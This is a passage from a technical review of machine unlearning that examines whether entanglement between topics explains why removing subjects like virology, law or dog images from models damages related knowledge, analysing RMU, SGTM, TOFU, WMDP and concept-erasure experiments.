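| 95° | 0.008 | 0.996B | −0.087B |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.866B | −0.5B |
| 150° | 0.75 | 0.5B | −0.866B |

Some safety-training methods aim for the free gain directly, by removing the part of each update that would change the capabilities.

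The table also shows a weakness of the tax rate. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so 60° and 120° have the same rate, although at 60° the full safety gain raises capability by 0.5B. Safety gains raise capability at every acute angle. Young calls this possibility a "negative tax", but elsewhere describes angles near 0° as the hardest case, in which any safety gain reduces capability by nearly as much. By the paper's formula, safety and capability rise together near 0°, and the hardest case is 180°. The rate can also make a loss look smaller than it is. At 95° the rate is below 1%, but the full safety gain reduces capability by almost 9% of the budget.

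A developer protecting several capabilities also cannot add up their separate rates to get the combined rate. In the toy model, the virology direction has a rate of 0.64 with medicine and 0 with algebra, but the rate is 1 when both are protected, because no free direction remains.

Young's safety direction represents safe behaviour as a whole, so applying the theory to single topics extends it. For a restriction on virology, v would become the direction in which the model loses virology, and c could represent medicine. If the two subjects have a cosine of 0.8, they are 37° apart, and the direction of losing virology is 143° from medicine. The model would then lose 0.8B of medicine by forgetting virology at full strength, but it could forget 0.6B of virology without losing any medicine. The loss at full strength would be greater for subjects with a higher cosine, as the entanglement hypothesis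 predicts.

The extension may not hold, because the theory describes small changes near the original model and unlearning can make large ones. The theory also works mainly with a single safety direction, and a subject like virology may need many. Young suggests that even distinguishing a homework chemistry question from one about making something dangerous may take more than one direction.

### Overlap that a wider model would lose

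Young also distinguishes intrinsic from incidental overlap using a model's *width*, which is the length of the list of numbers in each representation. The intrinsic overlap between two concepts is the cosine that would remain if the width grew without limit. The incidental overlap is the difference between that value and the cosine in a real model.

Incidental overlap shrinks because random directions in a wide space are almost at right angles. At width d, the squared cosine between two of them averages 1/d. If m capabilities have nothing intrinsically to do with safety, and their directions are random, the tax rate is approximately

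τ ≈ τ₀ + m/d

where τ₀ is the sum of the squared intrinsic overlaps. With 40 unrelated capabilities, the incidental part would be about 0.04 at a width of 1,024 and 0.01 at a width of 4,096. The intrinsic part would stay the same. The incidental part shrinks only if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the width. If a model twice as wide also has twice as many unrelated skills to protect, the rate does not improve.

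Young proposes that future work measure the tax rate for one task in a family of models of increasing width, to see whether it keeps falling or levels off. Young predicts that it will keep falling for arithmetic and translation but level off for persuasive writing and chemistry. Young argues that persuasion and manipulation both depend on judging what a reader believes and which framing will sway them, and that the same chemistry underlies useful and dangerous compounds.

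If the same split applies to single topics, damage to knowledge far from the restricted topic should fade as models grow, while damage to knowledge near it should remain. A developer restricting virology in a very large model would then have little reason to worry about the model's algebra, but would still have to worry about its knowledge of medicine.

### Do models mix unrelated concepts?

Incidental overlap is a serious problem only if models pack unrelated concepts together. For several years, most researchers who study the inner workings of models thought they did, based largely on evidence from *neurons*, the individual units of a network. In 2023, Anthropic described many neurons as *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Its best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

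Work from 2026 challenges this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a language model as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate mixed concepts. Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles" and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

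Cammarata also trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, but did not combine unrelated ones. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had several more specific neurons. If language models behave the same way, those short of room would mostly merge closely related concepts. Restricting virology in a small model would then do extra damage to its knowledge of medicine, and Young's assumption that incidental overlap falls on random capabilities would be wrong.

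*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines both what makes neurons respond and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

Even when a neuron has one clear meaning, switching it off may damage knowledge outside the restricted topic. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" to the output, both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who switched it off to restrict hacking might also damage an answer about the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so other facts that use the same concepts seem most at risk.

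The number of neurons that a model uses at once also matters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter at any one moment. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that their sparsity figures come from a single model, and repeats the measurement on 23 models. The test keeps the most active neurons for each token, switches off the rest, and measures how many a model needs to keep error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

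These figures give a rough estimate of how much sharing would occur by chance. If two unrelated tokens drew their neurons at random, each would share about 38% of its neurons with the other in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 22% in the largest. Incidental sharing would therefore fall with size, as in Young's theory, but slowly, dropping by less than half while the total number of neurons grew roughly 35-fold. Real tokens don't draw neurons at random, so the actual figures could be quite different.

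Evidence from safety training suggests much more entanglement than the neuron studies do. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models, with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters each, for a *subspace*, or set of directions, that governs safety and little else. They extracted the directions in which each model's parameters changed most during alignment training, then trained the aligned models further on either maths problems or harmful answers. Both kinds of training used these directions to about the same extent. Restricting an update to them preserved more of its effect than restricting it to random directions, whether the effect was better maths or more harmful answers.

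They also tried using the alignment directions as a filter. They trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay along those directions. The models became less harmful but also lost some of what they had learned about maths. Removing random directions instead reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, and the models lost less of the maths.

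Ponkshe and colleagues also found no separate safety subspace elsewhere. Updates from harmful training overlapped more with updates from maths training than with those from alignment. The models' representations of two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with their representations of maths problems. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*. The later addition of "Linearly" narrows the claim, because the tests cover only separation along straight directions.

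Both sets of findings could be right. A neuron can have a single meaning and still take part in many tasks, as the "John" neuron does, and safety may be a way of using many neurons rather than a concept with neurons of its own. Ponkshe and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with those of Young, who infers from the small losses of some recent training methods that safety is nearly at right angles to most capabilities. But Young's theory is about one direction in the representations, while most of Ponkshe and colleagues' tests compare large sets of directions in the parameters. A single direction could have little overlap with capabilities even if the larger sets overlap.

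Their results also complicate measuring entanglement through shared parameters. The updates for maths problems and harmful answers overlap well above chance, even though the two have little subject matter in common. Ponkshe and colleagues attribute this to directions in which almost any training has large effects. If they are right, almost any two topics will overlap somewhat, and only the overlap beyond that of an unrelated pair will reflect the subject matter. The rest would come from training itself, and better training methods might reduce it.

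## What happens to the cost when entanglement is varied in an experiment?

If shared structure causes the damage, changing the amount of sharing should change the damage. It is hard to change the sharing without changing anything else. Since 2020, researchers have tried to do this by erasing different kinds of information from one model, choosing different examples to forget, rearranging the training text, and training models on the same text in ways that make them store it differently.

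### Erasing grammar from BERT

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) is an early experiment of this kind, though it wasn't designed to study restriction. It tested which facts about grammar BERT, an early language model from Google, uses to predict words. A simple classifier can often tell from BERT's representation of a word whether the word is a noun, which shows that the information is present but not that BERT uses it. So Elazar and colleagues erased the information and measured how much worse BERT's predictions became.

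To erase a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it and removed from every representation the directions that the classifier relied on. They then trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until a classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They used this same stopping point for every property. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT still got right when given the whole sentence.

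| Property erased | Directions removed | Before | After erasing it | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

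Erasing information about phrase boundaries did not harm BERT's performance, although a classifier could find the boundaries with 83–85% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information at an earlier stage and no longer need it at the last one. Across the six properties, the classifier's accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure. An ability can therefore share representations with information it doesn't depend on, which is a problem for any measure of entanglement based on representations alone.

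Removing grammatical role from BERT's representations lowers accuracy by 87 points, the largest drop of the properties tested, but removing 738 random directions lowers it by 82. The representations contain only 768 numbers, so either operation leaves very little. Subtracting the drop caused by random removal changes the ranking, leaving 44 points for detailed part of speech, 28 for broad part of speech, 9 for type of name and 5 for grammatical role. The subtraction probably understates the effect of removing role, because random removal left so little accuracy to lose. Even so, removing more directions does more damage, whichever property is removed, and an experiment on entanglement has to separate that damage from the effect of entanglement.

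### Choosing which images to forget

Zhao and colleagues varied entanglement by choosing different pictures for an image classifier to forget. They ranked the training pictures in CIFAR-10 by how far each one's representation was from the average representation. The 3,000 farthest became the low-entanglement forget set, and pictures further down the ranking became the medium and high sets. They then applied eight unlearning methods to each set and tuned every method for its best result.

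Their score compares the unlearned model's accuracy with that of a model retrained without the forgotten pictures. They measure the gap between the two accuracies on the forget set, the retain set and new test pictures, subtract each gap from 1, and multiply the results. The score is 1 if the accuracies match on all three sets, while gaps of 5, 1 and 2 percentage points give 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.92.

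Every method scored lower on the high-entanglement set than on the low-entanglement one. The score for further training on the retain set alone fell only from 0.95 to 0.91, while the score for training on random wrong labels fell from 0.77 to 0.44. Scores were also lower with high entanglement on two other image datasets and in other networks.

But the score of the untouched model also fell, from 0.94 to 0.76. That model had not undergone any unlearning, so the fall cannot be damage. The untouched model labels all the forget pictures correctly in both cases, while a retrained model gets 95% of the low set right and only 77% of the high set, so the high set contains more to forget. Zhao and colleagues measured this as *memorisation*, the amount by which training on a picture raises the model's chance of labelling that picture correctly. It averaged 0.08 in the low set and 0.39 in the high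 set. In a separate experiment, they also found that most methods do worse on more memorised pictures, so memorisation could account for some of the effect they attribute to entanglement.

The separate accuracies also complicate the paper's explanation that wrong labels spread to similar pictures in the retain set. SalUn, which also trains on wrong labels, scored 0.62 on the high set, but its accuracy on retained pictures was 99.97%, up from 91% with the low set. It scored badly mainly because it forgot too much, labelling only 41% of the forget pictures correctly, compared with 77% for the retrained model. Results on CIFAR-100 fit the explanation better, as SalUn's accuracy on retained pictures fell from 99.95% with the low set to 91% with the medium one.

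Comparing forget sets always carries this risk, because the sets differ in more than their overlap with the retain set. For example, virology and an imaginary author also differ in how many texts mention them, how well the model has learned them and how varied the wording is.

### The same facts in different passages

One way around the problem is to keep the facts fixed and change only how the training text presents them. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, trained existing models further on 862 facts about 100 fictional people, then tried to make them forget 100 of the facts, chosen at random. In one version, each fact had its own short text. In another, a single paragraph combined everything about a person, so that a man's birthplace, job, wife and sons might share a couple of sentences. A third version also used one paragraph per person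 but gave each fact its own sentence. All three versions paraphrased everything three ways.

They traced a retain–forget trade-off curve for each model, rescaled it to the model's starting knowledge, and measured the area under it. An area of 0.5 means the model lost the target facts and the facts it was meant to keep at the same rate, and higher values mean more selective forgetting. Each range below covers two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and the *task vector* method, with one or three texts per fact to unlearn from. The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, then moves the original's parameters in the opposite direction.

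| Model | Separate texts | One paragraph, separate sentences | One paragraph, facts woven together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.62–0.72 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.63–0.67 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.62–0.71 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.54–0.58 |

When the text wove the facts together, unlearning was barely selective. Putting the facts in separate sentences restored most of the lost selectivity in Llama but only about a quarter of it in Qwen. Weaving the facts together had a weaker effect in one test on the TOFU authors, where gradient ascent on Llama scored 0.58 with woven text and 0.63–0.64 with separate texts. Even with training on the retained facts during unlearning, Llama scored about 0.64 on separate texts about the fictional people and 0.52–0.56 on woven ones.

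This overlap comes from how the texts are written, not from the subject matter or the size of the model, since a man's birthplace has no more to do with his job in one version than in another. If the same holds for a model's original training, the cost of removing a topic depends partly on whether its facts appear in separate texts or beside facts worth keeping. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on paragraphs that mix facts about a person links all of them to that person's name, but they did not look inside the models.

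Rearranging the text may also change how firmly the model learns each fact, which the researchers found matters too. Llama's score under gradient ascent fell from 0.62–0.63 to 0.56–0.58 when they paraphrased only the facts to be forgotten, and most scores rose when they paraphrased only the retained facts. Virology could therefore be harder to remove than an imaginary author because it appears in many texts, even if it shared nothing with medicine.

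### Six models trained on the same encyclopedia

In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues kept the training text fixed as well. They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, where biology, the target topic, made up about 3.7% of the text. The models differed in how much of their training used *selective gradient masking* (SGTM), which steers what a model learns about a topic into a few chosen parameters.

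SGTM reserves a small part of the network for biology, here 1 of 32 attention heads (components that carry information between words) and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each of the model's 16 layers. Biology articles change only the reserved parameters. For a random tenth of the other articles, the model runs with the reserved part switched off, so the model learns to work without that part. The remaining articles train the whole network as usual. SGTM was designed for developers to delete the reserved part afterwards, but Wybitul and colleagues left it in place because they wanted only to separate biology from other knowledge before trying to unlearn it. They used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps.

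They checked the separation with three measures. The first was Zhao and colleagues' Entanglement Score. The second, *maximum mean discrepancy*, compares two sets of representations after a transformation that makes differences in shape count as well as differences in average. The third, the *sliced Wasserstein distance*, estimates how far the points in one set would have to move to match the other, measured along many random directions. By all three measures, biology moved away from the retain set as the share of SGTM rose. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fall into two groups rather than being evenly spaced.

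Biology also separated from the adjacent topics of medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences, though only about two-thirds as much. The adjacent and retain articles moved apart slightly too, although SGTM treated them alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect this happened because medical articles contain unlabelled biology.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- *Weighted gradient ascent* raises the error on biology, concentrating on the words the model predicts most confidently, while it trains on retain articles.
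- *Weight divergence regularisation* pushes all the parameters away from their starting values while it trains on retain articles. It never uses the biology articles.
- RMU, the method of Li and colleagues, uses both the biology and the retain articles.

They tried four to six settings of each method, repeated each setting five times, and compared the models at the point where the error on biology had risen by 0.4. This rise means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token has fallen by about a third.

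| Method | Far cost in the most entangled model | Near cost in the most entangled model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times that of the most separated models | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | Slightly higher, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the clearest result, as its costs divided the models into the same two groups as the measures of separation did. Under RMU, the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the well-separated ones, although its biology was still highly entangled. Wybitul and colleagues also think RMU's costs were too small for them to detect an order among the models on adjacent topics. Weight divergence may have gained least from separation because it doesn't target biology, though they did not test this.

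This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes part of the damage, because the text, the topic and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. It is not conclusive because, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, changing the training could have changed other properties of the models. An obvious candidate is *localisation*, or where in the network the knowledge sits, since SGTM is designed to gather a topic into a few parameters. Biology might be easier to remove from such a model because it is concentrated in those parameters, even if its representations still resembled those of other topics.

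The models also had different errors before unlearning began. Each comparison starts from the model's own initial error, so models with the same rise of 0.4 may not have lost the same share of what they knew. Only one model was trained at each level of SGTM, and the five repeats covered only the unlearning, so chance differences in training could explain an odd result like the 20% model's.

If the causal reading is right, damage to a neighbouring subject does not necessarily result from the subject matter, even when the two subjects are closely related. All six models learned the same subject from the same articles, so intrinsic overlap cannot explain the difference between them. Under weighted gradient ascent, different training avoided about three-quarters of the near cost.

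### Erasing dogs and castles from an image generator

Wybitul and colleagues varied the model and kept the topic fixed, so they could not compare topics. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) compared topics in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, one at a time, and tested whether the generator could still draw similar things.

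To measure entanglement, the researchers ran 50 prompts for each concept and recorded the generator's internal activity halfway through drawing. They counted a target prompt as overlapping if its activity was as close to the activity for a similar concept as two typical target prompts are to each other. The overlap score, which is the share of target prompts that overlap, was 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles.

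They measure near cost with *Neighbor Preservation*. They prompt the altered generator for pictures of the similar concepts, have an image classifier label them, and report the classifier's accuracy as a score, with its accuracy on the original generator's pictures set to 100. With STEREO, an aggressive erasure method, preservation fell steadily as overlap rose.

| Erased concept | Overlap | Neighbor Preservation |
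|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 |

STEREO erased four of the five targets completely and 93% of the cats, so unequal forgetting explains little of this. The list of similar concepts is a bigger problem. For dogs, the list is puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, which are all dogs. A generator that could still draw a labrador would not have forgotten dogs, which means much of the damage measured there is the intended effect. The list for castles includes palaces and cathedrals, which a developer would have more reason to keep. The contrast between 32 and 2 therefore overstates how much extra harm entanglement does.

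Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that some damage is unavoidable. Let κ be the overlap, ε the highest chance that the erased concept still appears in a picture, and L the most that this chance can change when the generator's internal activity moves by one unit. The activity for the target's prompts must then move by at least (1 − ε)/L. If other concepts share a fraction κ of the target's region, they should move too, by an average of at least

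κ(1 − ε)/L

With the same ε and L, the minimum for dogs is 3.3 times that for castles. The argument assumes that an edit must move everything in the target's region, including requests for other concepts that happen to fall there. It also treats the share of the target's region that other concepts occupy as the share of other requests that fall inside the region, and these can be very different. For example, five dog breeds out of a hundred other concepts could cover 89% of the region for dogs, while the remaining 95 concepts fall outside it and need not move.

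Under STEREO, erasing dogs moved the internal activity for similar concepts 3.4 times as far as erasing castles did, close to the prediction. But Wang and colleagues took the overlap scores from one layer and measured the movement at another. At that second layer, castles had a slightly higher overlap score than cats (0.39 against 0.36), yet erasing cats moved the activity for similar concepts three times as far. The castle score also fell from 0.77 early in the drawing process to 0.20 late in it, although the ranking of the concepts stayed much the same.

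To check that castles alone were not producing the trend, they added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, and tried four methods on each. Average preservation fell from 65.0 to 58.8 as overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The correlation was negative for every method, but with five concepts, none was statistically significant on its own. These results suggest a much weaker effect than STEREO had on the original five.

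### Size of the effect and larger models

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on the original concepts, and none combined an average erasure above 90% with an average preservation above 80. They conclude that entanglement imposes a trade-off, and that the method only decides where on it a developer ends up. Their averages also leave much room for better methods. STEREO and another method, RECE, both erased over 99% of the targets when a prompt named them, and the target reappeared in only 3–4% of pictures from prompts that hinted at it without naming it. But RECE scored 56 for preservation, while STEREO scored 18. That 38-point gap, at nearly equal erasure, is larger than the 30-point gap between castles and dogs under STEREO.

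The difference between methods is even larger in the Wikipedia experiment. The far cost of RMU was roughly a hundredth of that of weight divergence, whereas separating biology from the rest reduced the cost of any one method by a factor of 4 at most. This comparison may make RMU look better than it is, since a method can raise a model's error on a topic without permanently removing the knowledge. Still, a developer who wants to limit the damage from a restriction would probably gain more from replacing a bad method than from choosing a less entangled topic.

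The factor of 4 is also unlikely to hold for a large commercial model. A network with 254 million parameters has little capacity, and if Young's theory is right, much of its overlap is incidental and would shrink in a wider network, leaving SGTM less to separate. But a larger model also learns connections between biology and medicine that a small one misses, which could raise the near cost. Wybitul and colleagues measured errors in predicting Wikipedia text, and nobody knows how a fourfold difference in that error would affect the answers a medical student gets.

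Results from image generators suggest that model size alone doesn't determine how entangled a topic is. In SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, the overlap score for cats fell from 0.77 to 0.65, but the score for castles rose from 0.27 to 0.72. Damage in SDXL was greater for concepts with higher overlap scores in that model. After a milder erasure method, preservation was 91 for cats, 85 for castles and 77 for dogs. The method also erased dogs less completely than cats, so stronger forgetting cannot explain the lower preservation for dogs. If language models vary in the same way, a developer would have to measure how entangled virology is in each new model.

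## Which topics have proved costly to unlearn?

Developers want to remove real subjects from models that have already been trained on text not designed for an experiment. Researchers have compared several such subjects, mostly in small open models from 2023 and 2024. The best-known comparison is from 2024, when Li and colleagues published the WMDP test and RMU, an unlearning method that many later papers use as a baseline.

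### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the model on two sets of texts. Each set has its own *loss*, a number that training is meant to reduce.

The *forget loss* applies to texts on the target topic. Before training, the developer picks a random direction u and multiplies it by a large number c. For every token in a target text, the loss is the squared distance between that fixed point and the model's current representation at one chosen layer, h_new:

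forget loss = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖²

Lowering this loss moves the representations of all the target tokens towards the same distant, meaningless point. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the later layers have difficulty processing representations this large.

The *retain loss* applies to other texts. It compares the current representation with the one in a frozen copy of the original model, h_old:

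retain loss = average of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, so a higher α protects the other texts more. It updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

Training does not protect an adjacent topic that appears in neither set. Suppose the changed layer is as simple as the earlier toy model, with virology at (1, 0), medicine at (0.8, 0.6) and algebra at (0, 1). If training moves the representation of virology and holds that of algebra still, the representation of medicine moves 0.8 times as far as that of virology, in the same direction.

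Medical texts in the retain set would counteract this movement. Li and colleagues collected retain sets on general biology and computing, but RMU worked better with ordinary Wikipedia articles. According to them, texts too similar to the targets teach the model the unlearned material again. Some of the harm RMU does to closely related knowledge may therefore come from this choice of retain set.

### Biology, cybersecurity and chemistry

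Li and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge together. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on WMDP cybersecurity, but only from 58.1% to 57.1% on MMLU overall. Two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, lost 2.0 and 1.1 points on MMLU and ended with similar WMDP scores.

The damage was concentrated in a few subjects. Scores fell sharply in virology and computer security but held up in college biology and college computer science. Li and colleagues conclude that RMU removes too much, because it removed introductory virology knowledge. The first version of their paper describes an earlier method, CUT, which, like RMU, pushes the representations of hazardous texts in a chosen direction. CUT's scores show the same pattern.

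| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before | After CUT | Yi-34B before | After CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Both models ended up scoring at about the level of guessing on virology. Yi lost much more computing knowledge than Zephyr, including 15 points in college computer science. But Yi had more of that knowledge to begin with, and Li and colleagues tuned the two models separately, so the difference may not be due to Yi's size.

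WMDP also has chemistry questions, but Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general abilities. They made that judgement in advance, not from an experiment. They were most optimistic about biology, where they thought a model could forget, for example, the history of bioweapons programmes without losing much that helps with countermeasures. They thought most cybersecurity knowledge was useful to both attackers and defenders.

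Their experiment can't test this expectation because it removed both subjects at once. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) removed them separately from two other models. They compared their own method, also called CRISP, with RMU and with ELM, which trains a model to treat the target topic as it would a harmless one. "General biology" and "general computing" in the table are MMLU questions at high-school and college level.

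| Model and method | WMDP biology | General biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELM | 68 → 41 | 77 → 62 | 41 → 31 | 54 → 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 68 → 35 | 77 → 68 | 41 → 34 | 54 → 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 68 → 31 | 77 → 74 | 41 → 29 | 54 → 53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ELM | 55 → 28 | 55 → 41 | 34 → 29 | 39 → 29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 55 → 28 | 55 → 49 | 34 → 29 | 39 → 36 |
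| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 55 → 30 | 55 → 54 | 34 → 27 | 39 → 38 |

With ELM and RMU, removing biology damaged other knowledge more than removing cybersecurity did in both models, the opposite of what Li and colleagues expected. But the models contained much more hazardous knowledge of biology before unlearning, so there was more to remove. With RMU on Gemma, general biology fell 0.24 points for every point drop in the WMDP score, while general computing fell 0.57. On Llama, biology still had the larger loss by this measure. The computing scores come from only about 100 questions, so a few lucky guesses could change the order. These results don't establish which subject is harder to separate from related knowledge.

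### Economics, law and physics

Li and colleagues also removed three ordinary school subjects from Zephyr-7B, one at a time, and tested a related subject after each removal. They chose subjects they considered relatively separate from the rest of MMLU and built the forget sets from openly licensed textbooks.

| Subject removed | Its score, before and after RMU | Related subject | Before | After RMU | After CUT |
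|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 | 29.2 | 33.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 | 41.2 | 36.8 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 | 37.0 | 32.4 |

After RMU, scores on all three target subjects were close to guessing, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Jurisprudence scores fell sharply under both methods, but the losses in mathematics and econometrics depended on the method. CUT barely changed the mathematics score and lowered econometrics by almost 9 points, whereas RMU lowered mathematics by about 5 points and econometrics by about 4.

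The simplest explanation for the collapse is that jurisprudence, the theory of law, shares most of its vocabulary with law. Li and colleagues give no figures for word overlap, but a later experiment offers an indirect check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, trained classifiers to recognise questions on each removed subject. The law classifier mistook 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions for law. The economics classifier made no such mistakes on 114 econometrics questions, and the physics classifier made 2 on 370 questions in high-school and college mathematics. Jurisprudence, which was confused with the removed subject most often, was also the neighbouring subject that RMU damaged most. Its loss may not be a side effect, however, since a model that has forgotten law can hardly be expected to remember legal theory.

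One-way dependence would explain why unlearning physics with CUT did little damage to mathematics, since physics relies on mathematics far more than the reverse. RMU's results fit this less well, because mathematics lost slightly more than econometrics. The test is also weaker because Li and colleagues removed most equations and exercises from the physics textbooks in the forget set, so the unlearning run used physics text with much of the mathematics already taken out. A proper test of dependence would also unlearn mathematics and measure the effect on physics.

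A weak starting score can also hide damage, because a small drop in points can be a large share of what the model knew. Guessing earns 25%, so Zephyr had only 9.6 points to lose in mathematics, compared with 20.6 in econometrics and 46.3 in jurisprudence. RMU removed 56% of that margin in mathematics, 21% in econometrics and 74% in jurisprudence, while CUT removed 11%, 43% and 84%. The econometrics loss under RMU amounts to five questions out of 114, which could be chance. The jurisprudence loss under RMU is 37 questions out of 108.

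The overall MMLU score fell by 1.5 points after RMU removed physics, 3.6 after economics and 4.1 after law. These drops overstate the harm to unrelated subjects because they include lower scores on the subjects RMU was meant to remove. Professional and international law make up about 12% of MMLU's questions, so the losses there account for a large part of the 4.1-point drop.

### Invented authors

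Maini and colleagues found that making a model forget imaginary authors does more than minimal damage, which would be unexpected if entanglement were the main cause. They tried four methods on TOFU: plain gradient ascent, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the authors to keep, gradient ascent while holding the model's predictions about those authors close to the original ones, and training the model to say that it didn't know the answer.

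When the task was to forget 10 or 20 authors, all four methods caused large losses elsewhere, and models sometimes produced gibberish on every test. When asked about one author's future career, one model's answer trailed off into repetitions of the word "running". Forgetting only two authors did much less harm, but it didn't work, since a statistical test could still easily distinguish the unlearned models from models that had never been trained on data about those authors.

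In one run, Maini and colleagues made Llama-2-7B forget 10 imaginary authors by combining gradient ascent with training on other imaginary authors it was meant to remember. They tracked how much of each correct answer the model could reproduce. Its answers about the authors it was meant to remember got much worse, as did its answers about the forgotten ones. Answers about real authors deteriorated less, and answers about general world facts hardly changed. Maini and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of "knowledge entanglement".

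Whether they are right depends on what entanglement means. In TOFU, facts about one imaginary author, such as a birthplace, imply nothing about the others. If topics are entangled only when their facts imply one another, TOFU is a clear case of damage without entanglement.

The biographies do share a format. GPT-4 wrote them all from one template, which covered details such as birthplace, genre, awards and the parents' professions, and it put the author's full name in the questions. The models then learned all 200 authors in the same short training run. A model could easily use the same internal steps to answer "What does this author's father do?" for every author. Making the right answer less likely for one author would then disturb the answers for the others. This would count as entanglement under the internal definition that Wybitul and colleagues use, even though the facts are unrelated.

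This reply may be circular. Almost any two texts have something in common, so one can always find a resemblance to explain the damage afterward. Similar format should count as evidence for the entanglement hypothesis only if researchers measure the similarity beforehand and it predicts the damage.

The order may instead reflect when the models learned each topic. They learned the imaginary authors last, in a brief period of extra training, but had seen real authors and world facts throughout their original training. Recently learned facts may be more fragile. Researchers could test this by teaching a model some unrelated facts, such as the rules of an imaginary sport, in the same session as the imaginary authors. If the model kept those facts after unlearning but lost the other imaginary authors, recency could not be the reason.

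### Detecting the topic and blocking it

Papers on other methods report far smaller losses of related knowledge for the same subjects. Liu and colleagues' *embedding-corrupted prompts* method is a filter that leaves the model's parameters unchanged, although they call it unlearning. A classifier flags prompts about the target topic, and the system adds noise to their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens as they enter the model. Other prompts go through unchanged. The developer adjusts the amount of noise until the answers resemble those of a model that never learned the topic.

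On Zephyr-7B, the method reduced all three WMDP scores to between 24% and 27%, and MMLU stayed at 58.9%. Four larger models, the biggest with 236 billion parameters, also lost nothing on MMLU. One of the three subjects removed was chemistry, which Li and colleagues had avoided removing because doing so might weaken the model's other abilities. In the economics, law and physics test, the scores in econometrics, jurisprudence and mathematics did not change.

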